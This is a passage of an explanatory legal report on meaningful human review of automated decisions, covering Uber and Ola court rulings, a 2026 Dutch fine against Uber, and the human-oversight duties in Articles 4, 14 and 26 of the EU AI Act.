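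The District Court accepted the description of the team without examining anyone's qualifications. The published accounts of the appeal mention no finding about training or expertise. BDK Advokati writes that the person who intervenes must be authorised and competent, which matches the regulators' guidelines, but this is its own commentary. The Court of Appeal found against Uber because it could not tell what Uber's employees had contributed to these three decisions. Evidence that they were trained or skilled fraud investigators would not have shown this.

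Uber said that people carried out the review, and employees in Kraków may well have handled every case. The court could accept this and still rule against Uber on the ground that the employees' role was symbolic.

In *ADM Case Law under the GDPR*, Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna (2022) surveyed decisions by European courts and data protection authorities and found that these bodies look at an organisation's reporting lines, including whether the reviewer has the authority and competence to reverse an outcome. They also look at its internal policies and at whether it trains staff effectively, for example on what to consider besides the software's recommendation. The paper's example is a decision by the Portuguese data protection authority about a university that used software to monitor online exams.

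All of these are features of the organisation that make a real review possible, and a regulator can check them from documents. Uber's protocols, which told employees to look beyond the software's signal, are the same type of evidence, but in 2023 the court found them unpersuasive without examples of their use.

### Ola and decisions without a reviewer

Courts have an easier task when no person took part in the decision. On the same day as the first Uber judgment, drivers won part of a similar case against Ola, another ride-hailing company. Ola's software deducted money from a driver's earnings if it classified a ride as invalid. The District Court held that these deductions were solely automated, and that they significantly affected drivers because they interfered with the drivers' rights under their agreement with Ola. It ordered Ola to explain the main criteria and their role in the decisions.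 As far as Gellert and colleagues knew, no court in Europe had ordered such an explanation before.

In 2021 the drivers lost their claims about Ola's other systems, which built earning profiles, detected irregularities and assigned trips, because they had not proved that these systems significantly affected them. They did much better in the Court of Appeal. Biber reports that its three judgments of April 2023 treated a range of Uber's and Ola's processes, including assigning rides and calculating prices and fraud probability scores, as automated decisions. For most of these processes, the dispute was about how much they affected drivers, and nobody had to assess the quality of a review.

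A newer case against Uber concerns the same systems. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of a collective claim on behalf of drivers in seven countries, alleges that Uber's software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides without human intervention. Some of the evidence is data that drivers obtained through access requests. Consultants who analysed those data for the claimants provisionally estimated that 48% of the Dutch drivers in the sample had come to earn less per hour, losing €7,508 a year on average.

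### The 2026 fine against Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about drivers. The case began when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, submitted complaints from 171 French drivers to the French authority, the CNIL. The Dutch authority took the lead because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. It had already fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly and €290 million in 2024 for transferring their data outside the EU.

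The latest fine concerns incidents between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's notice *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's system automatically suspended accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and closed them permanently if the ratings stayed low. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these automated decisions, and noted that Uber has since stopped the violations.

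CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) gives the legal basis as the "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The authority therefore had to prove only that no person was involved, which is easier than proving that a review was hollow. Decisions made by software alone leave no reviewer's name in the records, whereas a hollow review does, as with the careless loan employee's refusals. Despite its size, the fine is not evidence that regulators can detect hollow review.

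The fine and the 2023 judgment also concern different stages of Uber's process. In fraud cases, the authority objected to the temporary suspension, which came before the risk team's investigation. The Court of Appeal had considered the later permanent closure. A company could have a careful person decide every permanent closure and still breach Article 22 through the earlier suspension, if losing access to the app for some days significantly affects a driver. The authority evidently thought it does, because a suspended driver earns nothing through Uber.

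Uber denies the breach. In a news report reproduced in BHRRC's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions and deactivations*, the company called the fine disproportionate and said its policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute suspensions. It said suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it did not permanently close those accounts without human review. It also denied ever having automated permanent closures for low ratings.

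Uber has appealed, and no court has made a final decision yet. If Uber produces records of employees approving the closures for low ratings, a court may have to decide whether those approvals were real, which the authority did not need to do.

### Decisions in Austria, Italy and The Hague

Austria's public employment service planned to use software that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into three groups, which influenced how much support they would receive. A counsellor would formally have the last word. The Austrian data protection authority prohibited the system in August 2020, but the Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban that December. The court ruled that the system fell outside Article 22 because of the counsellor's role, and accepted the service's public-interest tasks as a legal basis.

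In December 2023, two weeks after SCHUFA, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court set that ruling aside. The counsellor's formal power to decide did not settle the matter, because the software's result might still largely determine what the counsellor did. The Austrian courts therefore had to ask how the counsellors' decisions depended on the software. This question addresses hollow review more directly than asking who signs the decision, but it is harder to answer for a planned system, which has no past decisions to examine.

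Italian decisions take two other approaches. Italy's education ministry assigned teachers to schools using software that sent thousands of them to the wrong posts. In September 2019 the administrative court of Lazio held that software may play only "a merely auxiliary and instrumental role" in such procedures and can never fully replace an official's inquiry and judgement. The case involved no human reviewer, so the court did not settle how an official who confirms the software's proposals could prove that the software was only auxiliary.

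The Italian data protection authority took a more practical approach. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna report that it faulted the delivery companies Deliveroo and Foodinho for failing to verify the accuracy of their decisions about riders. A regulator can check this from a company's test records, without reconstructing what an employee was thinking. If the bank had compared its software's scores with corrected payment histories, it might have discovered that the software counted mistaken bills. Such checks can uncover a faulty system even when every review is a formality, but they do not make any individual review more careful.

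Some courts avoid the question. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague considered SyRI, a Dutch government system that flagged people for investigation of possible welfare fraud. Biber reports that the court found that a risk report had a significant effect on a person's private life, but gave no opinion on whether it was an automated decision under the GDPR. The court found that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, and considered the GDPR question irrelevant to that issue.

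The table sets out the evidence on human involvement in the Uber and Austrian cases.

| Evidence | Case | How it fared |
|---|---|---|
| A specialised team, protocols and a unanimous decision, which the drivers did not dispute | Uber, 2021 | Accepted without testing |
| Protocols and two reviewers, which the drivers disputed, with no examples of their work | Uber, 2023, three drivers | Not enough |
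| An interview before the account closed, which the driver did not dispute | Uber, 2023, fourth driver | Made real intervention plausible |
| A privacy statement that described deactivation as automated | Uber, 2023 | Counted against Uber |
| Counsellors' formal power to make the final decision | Austrian employment service | Accepted in 2020, not enough in 2023 |
| Suspensions and closures in which no person took part | Uber fine, 2026 | Breach found; Uber has appealed |

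## What does the EU AI Act require of overseers?

The AI Act regulates human oversight in advance by placing duties on the companies that build and use high-risk systems. A provider must build its system so that people can oversee it effectively, and a deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act does not specify how much competence is enough, or how many of a system's errors an overseer should catch. In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest. For now, only a weaker duty to support employees' knowledge of AI applies.

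### Which systems the duties cover

The oversight duties apply only to software that meets the Act's definition of an AI system, which requires the software to infer from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. Many automated decisions come from simpler software. For example, a fine based purely on speed camera evidence can be a solely automated decision under the GDPR, but the camera may contain no AI system.

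The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two routes by which an AI system becomes high-risk. It may be a product, or the safety component of a product, that an independent body must assess under EU product law, as with many medical devices. Or its purpose may be listed in the Act's Annex III, which is exhaustive and covers specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential public and private services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. These uses include evaluating people's creditworthiness, selecting job applicants and deciding who is eligible for welfare benefits.

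Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Software for scoring private borrowers is therefore high-risk even before a bank uses it, but software that scores only companies, from their balance sheets, is not high-risk. Under the Commission's draft, a general-purpose system marketed for almost any task is high-risk if the provider's examples or advertising promote high-risk uses, even if the terms of service exclude them.

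### Adding a reviewer does not change the classification

Under the GDPR, careful human review can take a decision outside the scope of Article 22, but the AI Act has no equivalent. The European Commission writes in the draft that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", because it doesn't change what the system is for. The draft doesn't specifically mention reviewers who can't overturn the output, but the general rule covers them too. If a bank had such a reviewer check the output of its credit scoring software, it would still be using a high-risk system. If that reviewer were the only overseer, the bank would also fail to meet the requirement that overseers have authority.

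A provider can exempt a system with a purpose on the list if the system does one of four things:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves work that a person has already completed;
- it detects deviations from earlier patterns of decisions; or
- it prepares for an assessment.

The Commission reads these conditions narrowly. Human involvement may help a provider show that a task is procedural or preparatory, but it is not enough on its own to obtain the exemption. Software that sorts school applications by grade level could qualify, but software that recommends a result in an individual case does not count as preparatory, even if an official makes the final decision. A system that profiles people never qualifies, so the software that gave the loan applicant a score of 480 is high-risk whatever the bank's employees do.

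The draft comes closest to defining a real review when it discusses software that detects deviations, such as a program that compares officials' finished benefit decisions with earlier ones and flags the unusual cases. The software must not replace or influence the officials' assessment without "proper human review", which the Commission interprets as meaningful and comprehensive. The reviewer should consider the software's result together with the elements of the original assessment. Data protection authorities similarly demand that a reviewer consider all the relevant data, but the draft's standard applies only to providers that want this one exemption.

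### Article 14: what the provider must build

Under the main oversight requirement, set out on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design a high-risk system, including its screens and controls, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight should prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights in normal use and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse".

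The reference to misuse may cover employees who confirm decisions without properly reviewing them. The Act defines misuse as use outside the intended purpose, which includes the conditions of use in the provider's instructions. If those instructions tell employees to read an applicant's file before confirming a refusal, then confirming the refusal without reading the file is arguably misuse. A provider can easily foresee this, because automation bias is well known. Although the Act doesn't state this explicitly, the provider would then have to account for such misuse when designing the system. It could, for example, disable the "refuse" button until the employee has opened the file, though the employee might still not read it.

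A provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The disabled button is a built-in measure, while a rule that a colleague must check every tenth refusal would be for the bank to carry out.

Article 14 then lists what the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". They must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. In the loan example, one relevant limitation is that the software counts unpaid bills even after the phone company has withdrawn them. The GDPR guidelines don't make clear whether a reviewer who doesn't know this is competent. Under the AI Act, the software company would have to make it possible for the reviewer to know, if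 the company has noticed the problem itself.

Overseers must also be able to remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a system's output, which the Act calls "automation bias", particularly when the system provides information or recommendations for human decisions. Training or an on-screen reminder might satisfy this requirement, but neither gives a hurried employee more time to review each file.

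The next clause of Article 14 requires the system to enable overseers to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the tools and methods available. A credit score of 480, for example, means little to an employee who doesn't know how often people with that score fail to repay, or which entries lowered it. The clause does not expressly require an explanation of each score, so a provider could argue that a general guide to the scale is enough.

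Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output in any particular situation, or decide not to use the system. A screen with only a "confirm" button would fail this requirement. A harder case to judge is a screen on which an employee can confirm a refusal with one click but must write half a page to reverse it. The override exists, but the extra writing gives an employee with a queue of files a reason not to use it.

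Finally, overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or halt it in a safe state, through a "stop" button or a similar procedure. This ability is more useful to someone who monitors the whole system than to someone who reviews single files. For example, if a phone company announced that it had issued ten thousand mistaken bills, a bank manager could hold back all unsent refusals until the data were correct.

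### Enabling awareness and achieving it

All of these clauses require the provider to enable the overseer. Suppose the software company explains automation bias in its instructions and repeats the warning on the screen, but the careless employee still presses "refuse" after a glance at the score. Her click doesn't by itself put the company in breach, because the company enabled her to be aware of the bias. The click could count against the company if the law required it to ensure that she was aware.

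The weaker duty makes sense because a software company doesn't choose the bank's employees and can't see whether they are tired or afraid of their manager. But it also means a provider can comply even if most reviews done with its product involve no real scrutiny.

The duty to enable still has some force, because Article 14 also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively". Suppose the software company tests its screen on fifty trained bank employees, and forty-five of them confirm a score that is obviously wrong. The company would then struggle to argue that the screen allows effective oversight, even if all fifty had read the warning. A regulator could use this result against the company. But Article 14 does not require the company to run such a test.

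### Two people for remote biometric identification

Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in camera footage with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The requirement to verify "separately" addresses a weakness of two-person reviews like Uber's, in which the second employee may simply trust the first, but it doesn't make either person independent of the system. If the software shows two officers the same photograph with the same high similarity score, both may accept the match for the same bad reason. Recital 73 in the Act's preamble also suggests that it could be sufficient for the system's logs to record the two verifications automatically, although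 such a record wouldn't show whether either person had compared the faces.

EU or national law can lift the requirement for a two-person check in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where the legislator considers it disproportionate. A wrong match in these areas can do serious harm, such as a wrongful arrest.

Even where the exception applies, police may not take a decision with adverse legal effects on someone "based solely on the output" of a system that matches people from recorded footage, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. As in the GDPR, it is unclear whether "solely" covers a decision by an officer who confirms a match without examining it.

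### Article 26: whom the deployer must assign

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This is stricter than the provider's duty because the person must actually have the competence. A bank that assigns oversight to someone who can't interpret a credit score is in breach, even if the software company's instructions explain the score perfectly.

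A competent employee may still review files carelessly. The careless loan employee could have a finance degree, ten years of experience and a certificate from last month's training course. Article 26(2) governs whom the bank assigns, but whether a review is meaningful depends on what that person does with the file. The requirement of "support" comes closest to addressing this problem, since it could cover enough time per file and managers who accept overrides, but the Act does not define the term.

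The Act also does not determine which employees are overseers. Article 26(2) applies to the people the deployer assigns to oversight. Following Gaube and colleagues' distinction, a bank could assign oversight to a manager who audits a sample of decisions each week, and treat the employees who handle the files as ordinary users. The bank would then need to show the necessary competence only for the manager. The clause on automation bias counts against this arrangement, because it stresses systems that advise human decision-makers and so seems intended to cover those decision-makers. But Article 26 does not expressly require a deployer to make every user an overseer.

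Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to decide how to use their own staff and resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. A bank that deploys an AI system therefore decides how many employees review files, how long they get for each one and who answers their questions. It could hardly rely on this freedom to justify a schedule that makes the oversight measures impossible to carry out, though a schedule that only makes them difficult is probably lawful.

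Some further duties affect reviewers indirectly. Deployers must monitor how the system performs, and suspend its use if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. A bank can satisfy the monitoring duty, but not the duty to assign competent overseers, by following the internal governance rules of financial services law. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs, normally for at least six months, and tell people when a system listed in Annex III makes or assists decisions about them. The loan applicant would therefore learn that the bank had used such a system, even if an employee took the final decision, but not whether the employee had opened her file.

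### How the instructions for use connect the two companies

The provider and the deployer both have duties relating to the instructions for use. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 26* page quotes the Act's definition of these as the information a provider gives the deployer about a system's intended purpose and proper use. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe the oversight measures, and Article 26(1) requires the deployer to take technical and organisational steps to ensure that it uses the system as instructed.

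Under Article 26(1), a provider's instructions can turn the Act's general wording into specific obligations for the bank. If the instructions require reviewers to read the payment history before they see the score, and to handle no more than thirty files a day, a bank that assigned them sixty each would breach Article 26(1), although the Act itself sets no limit. The bank would also have to take steps to ensure that employees read the payment history. If a competent employee never did so, the bank could be in breach of Article 26(1), even though it might not be in breach of Article 26(2).

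If the provider's instructions only recommend "appropriate human oversight", the bank has almost nothing specific to follow. The provider has some reason to keep them vague, because a limit of thirty files makes its software more expensive to use. Vague instructions might breach Article 14, which expects the provider to identify suitable oversight measures for the deployer unless it builds enough of them into the system. A bank that develops its own scoring software writes its own instructions, so no other company depends on their clarity.

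### What the Act leaves undefined

The Act doesn't require overseers to hold any particular qualification or pass a test. It sets no limit on the number of cases per person and no interval for refresher training. It also doesn't require overseers to detect any particular share of a system's errors.

The lack of a fixed caseload limit is partly unavoidable, because the same two articles apply to credit scores, exam marking, border checks and surgical devices. Thirty cases a day could be far too many for one of these and far too few for another. But the legislators did set other numbers in the same articles, such as two people for a biometric match and six months for logs. They could have required each provider to state and justify a caseload limit for its own product.

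Because the standard is open-ended, a regulator has to argue in each case about what was "necessary". It can point to the system's risks, the provider's instructions and the practice of similar companies. A bank, for example, can answer that its employees have completed a course and have the authority to override the system, and the Act sets no numerical minimum that the regulator could use to show that this is too little.

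### The literacy duty now in force

Article 4, on AI literacy, has applied to providers and deployers of every kind of AI system since February 2025. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms.

The original text of Article 4, in Better Regulation's *Article 4 AI literacy*, required companies to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate AI systems on their behalf. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which is separate from the pending changes to the GDPR, replaced that text and entered into force on 27 July 2026. Companies must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" of the same people, but they need not "guarantee any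 specific level of AI literacy of any individual". They must still consider these people's technical knowledge, experience, education and training, the context of use, and the people on whom they will use the system.

Under the old wording, a regulator could ask whether a bank's employees knew enough, although the phrase "to their best extent" gave the bank some leeway. The regulator can now ask only what the bank did to help them learn. A bank that runs a sensible course on its credit scoring software has probably complied, even if half the employees who took it learned little. The legislators explained that a strict obligation did not suit all companies and that it placed an extra burden on smaller ones.

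Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) interprets the new text of Article 4 in its guidance page *AI literacy*. According to the agency, the article requires no certificate, standard training programme or AI officer. The agency still recommends that companies document their measures, and warns that a lack of AI literacy can be a breach of a duty of care, particularly if someone suffers harm.

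The change does not lower the standard for overseers of high-risk systems. The sentence about guarantees limits only the obligation in Article 4, and the Omnibus did not amend Article 14 or Article 26. Once the postponed duties apply, a bank may therefore not have to bring a marketing assistant to any particular level of knowledge, but it will still have to give its overseers the competence they need. Until then, Article 4 is the only provision of the AI Act that covers a loan reviewer's knowledge.

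### When the oversight duties begin

The legislators postponed the duties mainly because the technical standards, the guidance and the national authorities were not ready.

| Rule | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | 2 February 2025 | Already applies, with weaker wording |
| Oversight of systems on the Annex III list, such as credit scoring and hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
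| Oversight of high-risk AI in products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Older systems may be exempt for much longer. If a provider put a system on the market before the relevant date, the Act's high-risk duties apply only once the system's design changes significantly. The Omnibus's preamble says that putting one unit on the market before that date is enough. For example, if one bank lawfully buys a scoring product in November 2027, the provider can keep selling the unchanged product to other banks without meeting the new requirements. The exemption covers "operators", a term that includes deployers, so those banks would not have to assign competent overseers under Article 26 either.

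Companies often update credit scoring models, and a major redesign would end the exemption. Even without a redesign, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

### Supervisors and fines

National market surveillance authorities, which also check the safety of ordinary products, will enforce most of the oversight duties. For a bank's credit scoring, the Act normally gives this task to the national financial supervisor.

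The Omnibus makes the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, the exclusive supervisor of systems that run on a general-purpose AI model from the same company or group, and of systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. Only the first kind of system has exceptions, which cover products, critical infrastructure, the courts and certain systems from police, border authorities and financial institutions. The AI Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group of companies. A shop that buys recruitment software from an AI company therefore remains under national supervision, but the AI company may answer to the AI Office if it uses the software to screen its own applicants.

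During an inspection, AI Office staff may enter business premises, examine records and ask employees for oral or written explanations. They could ask a reviewer how she reached a particular decision and compare her answer with the file. Few reviewers in banks or welfare offices will meet AI Office staff, because those organisations mostly buy their systems from others.

Under Article 99 of the Act, a provider or deployer that breaches its duties for high-risk systems, including those on oversight, faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, and the Omnibus has extended this to somewhat larger "small mid-cap" companies. The GDPR allows higher fines for a breach of its Article 22, up to €20 million or 4% of turnover.

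Article 99 does not list the literacy duty among the breaches for which it sets these amounts. Member states must set the penalties for breaching that duty themselves. The AI Office, however, can fine the companies it supervises for breaching any provision that applies to them.

### Guidelines and standards still to come

The Commission has yet to explain in detail what Articles 14 and 26 require. Its draft guidelines from May 2026, on which it took comments until 23 July, deal only with whether a system is high-risk. They are not binding, and they refer to future guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers. The Omnibus requires such guidelines to cover Article 26 and the design requirements that include Article 14. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has written its own advice on Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*.

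Technical standards could matter more to providers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing them at the Commission's request. Once the EU publishes a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. A regulator would then have to show why following the standard was not enough.

In May 2026, draft standards on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management were open for public comment, according to *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) on the law blog Data Protection Report. None of the three was specifically about human oversight, and most of the other standards were still in preparation. A good oversight standard could fill some of the Act's gaps, such as by providing a method for testing whether trained users notice wrong outputs on a given screen. But a standard could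 also require only a list of documents and buttons, and the presumption would then protect providers whose customers don't review the outputs at all.

### Can a person oversee an AI agent?

AI agents are systems that pursue a goal through many steps they choose themselves. A bank's agent might collect payslips, query a credit agency, write to an employer, recalculate the applicant's budget and draft a refusal, all within a minute. Several agents may divide this work among themselves.

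Article 14 also applies to AI agents. The Commission's draft treats linked agents that together serve a high-risk purpose as a single high-risk system, so a bank can't avoid the rules by giving each agent one harmless task. Data Protection Report adds that an organisation that creates an agent for a high-risk purpose, such as sifting CVs, may become a provider. The bank would then be responsible for designing the oversight as well as staffing it.

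Article 14 seems to be written for systems whose behaviour a person can follow in real time. Overseers are expected to monitor the system's operation, interpret its output and override it in any particular situation. But an employee watching the loan agent can't assess forty steps in a minute. If she sees only the draft refusal, she may miss that the agent misread a payslip at step six. She may also press the stop button too late, after the agent has written to the applicant's employer.

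One reply is that a person can oversee the agent by deciding, before it starts, which data it may use, which actions it may take alone and where it must wait for approval. The bank could let the agent collect documents but not contact anyone outside the bank, and could hold every refusal until an employee has examined it. The agent could also stop automatically if two documents contradict each other.

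The wording of Article 14 gives this reply some support. Oversight measures must fit the system's level of autonomy, the provider may build them in before the system reaches the market, and overseers need the listed abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". But advance limits can't fully replace the power to override a particular output, because nobody can foresee every situation. For example, a person who had never heard of mistaken phone bills would not have written a rule about them. The most defensible design under Article 14 probably combines advance limits with pauses before steps that the agent can't undo.

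Such a design also requires a different competence. The loan employee needs to judge one applicant's file, while the person who sets an agent's limits has to predict how the agent could go wrong across thousands of files. Article 26(2) requires the "necessary" competence in both cases, without indicating how a bank could tell whether someone has it.

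## What do competence, training and authority mean in practice?

A reviewer needs to understand the subject and the system's limits, and must have information that the system did not use, as well as the power and time to disagree. The GDPR and the AI Act leave these needs largely undefined. The most detailed official guidance is on human intervention and was completed in July 2025 by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, but much of it consists of questions that an organisation must answer for itself. A separate EU law protects people who override automated systems in app-based work, but only four countries adopted the necessary national laws by the deadline of 2 December 2026.

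### The Dutch guidance and its status

The authority issued a first version for consultation in March 2025, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). It has four parts:

- the human, on what a person can judge that software cannot, and what that person must know;
- technology and design, on how the screen and the order of information influence the person;
- process, on when the review happens, how long it takes and whether the person can really overrule the system; and
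- governance, on training, testing and the organisation's own responsibility.

The final version covers the same four subjects, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' press release *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). It also appears to add AI literacy, based on Digital Policy Alert's summary of the final text, *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention in automated*. Several organisations had asked for this addition during the consultation.

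That summary also describes the guidance as a set of mandates, which is too strong. The authority calls the guidance a tool and, in the March version, expressly states that it is not a checklist. According to the authority's summary of comments on the guidance, respondents wanted to know its legal status (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025)).

The guidance still matters legally, because the authority that wrote it also enforces the GDPR in the Netherlands. In August 2025, the authority wrote to the Dutch tax administration about the software that selects tax returns for checks. The letter's annex, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), cites the final guidance for the view that time pressure or an unclear system can weaken a human review so much that the decision counts as solely automated.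 On this view, a bank's loan refusals could fall under Article 22 if the employees reviewing them have too little time, however well trained those employees are.

### Knowledge of the subject

The Dutch authority expects reviewers to have the knowledge and skills to make the decision themselves. It also asks organisations whether their reviewers could decide without the algorithm.

In one of its examples, software treats an exceptionally high amount as a sign of fraud, but someone had only misplaced a comma. A person who knew which amounts are normal would quickly recognise the typing error, even without understanding the software.

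The careful loan employee used this kind of knowledge when she judged that the applicant's car loan left too little income to repay another loan. A colleague who has never assessed a household budget could read the same file, form no opinion on whether the applicant could afford the new loan, and so have little reason to depart from the score.

Some expertise is hard to put into words, and the authority gives an example of how easily a score can make people doubt it. Software rates a job applicant 9 for leadership based on a cover letter. After the interview, an experienced assessor thinks the applicant lacks leadership, but begins to doubt this because the score looks more precise than an impression. A loan employee can defend her point about the car loan with simple arithmetic, but would find it harder to defend a feeling that the loan applicant's income is less secure than it looks. The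 authority accepts that such feelings can be wrong, and warns that people have biases that an algorithm may not have.

### Knowledge of the system's limits

A reviewer should also have at least a general understanding of how the algorithm reaches its results. According to the authority, a reviewer without this understanding would have to redo the whole assessment to know how much weight to give the result.

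The section on training suggests testing whether reviewers know which inputs matter most, how the output changes when an input changes, how often the algorithm makes mistakes, and which groups it may flag more often. Reviewers should also be able to recognise when an output is probably wrong.

These questions would help the bank. An employee who can explain what happens to a score when an unpaid bill appears is well placed to ask what happens when the phone company withdraws the bill. But she would need more than a general understanding to know about this fault; someone would have to notice it and tell her. Competence in this sense depends partly on how well the bank collects and shares what its employees discover.

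Case law also gives some support for training on the system's limits. The authority cites the Austrian employment service case for the principle that an organisation must train and instruct its staff not to accept an algorithm's results uncritically.

One person may not be able to master both the subject and the software. For specialised work such as medicine, the authority suggests a team in which the people who decide cases work with colleagues who can evaluate the algorithm. At a bank, a data analyst could answer loan employees' questions about unusual scores.

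Some respondents to the consultation went further and argued that meaningful review is impossible if nobody can explain the algorithm in an understandable way, as with some machine learning systems. The March version is more cautious, noting that techniques under development may provide enough insight. Respondents also asked whether organisations can impose requirements on outside developers, which matters to a bank that buys its scores.

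### Information the system did not use

A reviewer who sees only the software's input data can check its reasoning but may miss relevant facts that the data leaves out. In another of the authority's examples, an algorithm flags a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in later than colleagues. The reviewer notices that the employee had a dentist's appointment that day. A reviewer who knew warehouses and the algorithm well could still get this case wrong without access to information about the appointment.

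For the loan applicant, the corresponding information is the phone company's letter. The bank's software reads her payment history but not her correspondence. The careful employee can disregard the two bills only because the letter is in the file and the employee is allowed to consider it.

The authority therefore asks whether reviewers have or can obtain more information than the algorithm, and whether they can correct or supplement the data. It sometimes expects them to contact the person concerned, for example when an address field is empty because the address is protected. If reviewers are not free to decide which information is relevant, the decision may still count as solely automated because their assessment is not meaningful enough.

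Data protection law requires organisations to collect no more information than they need, and a request for further documents can burden the recipient. A bank should not ask every applicant for five years of correspondence in case a bill was mistaken, but it could ask those whose scores fell below 550 only because of unpaid bills. This would require software that shows the employee which entries lowered the score.

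### How the screen influences the reviewer

Even a reviewer with the right knowledge and information may give too much weight to what appears first and judge later information against it, which psychologists call anchoring. The authority warns that a label such as "potential fraudster" at the top of a file can influence everything the reviewer reads afterwards. A risk score in red may have a similar effect, because the colour suggests guilt before anyone has established it.

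The amount and context of the data also matter. An algorithm may use thousands of data points, far more than a person can take in, but a reviewer can learn almost nothing from a risk score of 0.5 on its own.

Suppose the bank's screen opens with the score, 480, in red and hides the payment history behind two menus. The employee formally has access to all the information she needs, but the design encourages her to stop at the score. The bank could show the applicant's income, debts and letters first and reveal the score only after the employee has noted a provisional view. The Dutch authority suggests a similar exercise in which reviewers decide some cases before the algorithm does and then compare the results.

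The authority also proposes two measures that may disrupt routine: varying how the software presents its results, and mixing in files on randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not flag, so that reviewers cannot assume every file is suspicious.

### The power and time to disagree

An employee may be formally authorised to overrule the software but unable to do so in practice. In the authority's example, monitoring software alerts a manager that an employee is underperforming. The manager sees at once that the alert concerns the wrong person and has the rank to act, but has never received instructions on how to change anything in the system.

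Lack of time is a common obstacle. The authority writes that a review becomes less meaningful the less time the reviewer has, but it sets no minimum because the right amount depends on the decision. It is also wary of daily quotas and commercial targets.

A quota also makes it harder to overturn a refusal than to confirm one. If the bank assigns an employee 60 files in an eight-hour day, she has eight minutes for each. That may be enough to confirm a refusal. But to approve the applicant with the two mistaken bills, she may have to read the letter, phone the company and write an explanation, which could take half an hour. She must then make up the time on other files.

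Approval rules can also discourage overrides. Suppose the employee can refuse a loan with one click but needs her manager's signature to approve one against the score. She can only propose an override, and the manager, who may never have opened the file, decides. The bank has a legitimate reason to control risky loans, but it could do so with less pressure towards refusal by having the manager check a sample of both confirmed refusals and overrides, or by requiring a signature only for overrides above a certain amount.

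An organisation can also steer its reviewers towards decisions that suit its commercial interests. The Dutch authority describes an intermediary that assesses claims for insurers and instructs its staff not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. Those reviewers may be experienced and have plenty of time, but they can't judge each claim independently.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how performance targets can discourage employees from using their formal powers. Between 2016 and 2019, the scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and issued debt notices when the figures differed. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review, according to *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Internal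 policies and performance targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. The EDPS attributes the failure to these priorities, since in theory the employees had the power and understanding to override the system.

### When training teaches people to agree

Fear of blame can keep reviewers from using their formal powers. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers could change the category, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. It also reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

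The Dutch guidance cites research by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zielenska, who found that advisers rarely went against the algorithm. According to the advisers' handbook, the system recorded every change. One adviser recalled that a trainer, who had helped design the tool, warned staff not to correct profiles because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves.

This training reduced the advisers' authority. An organisation's records would accurately show that staff had attended a course and had permission to override the system. A regulator would learn more by reading the course material or asking advisers what they expected to happen if they disagreed.

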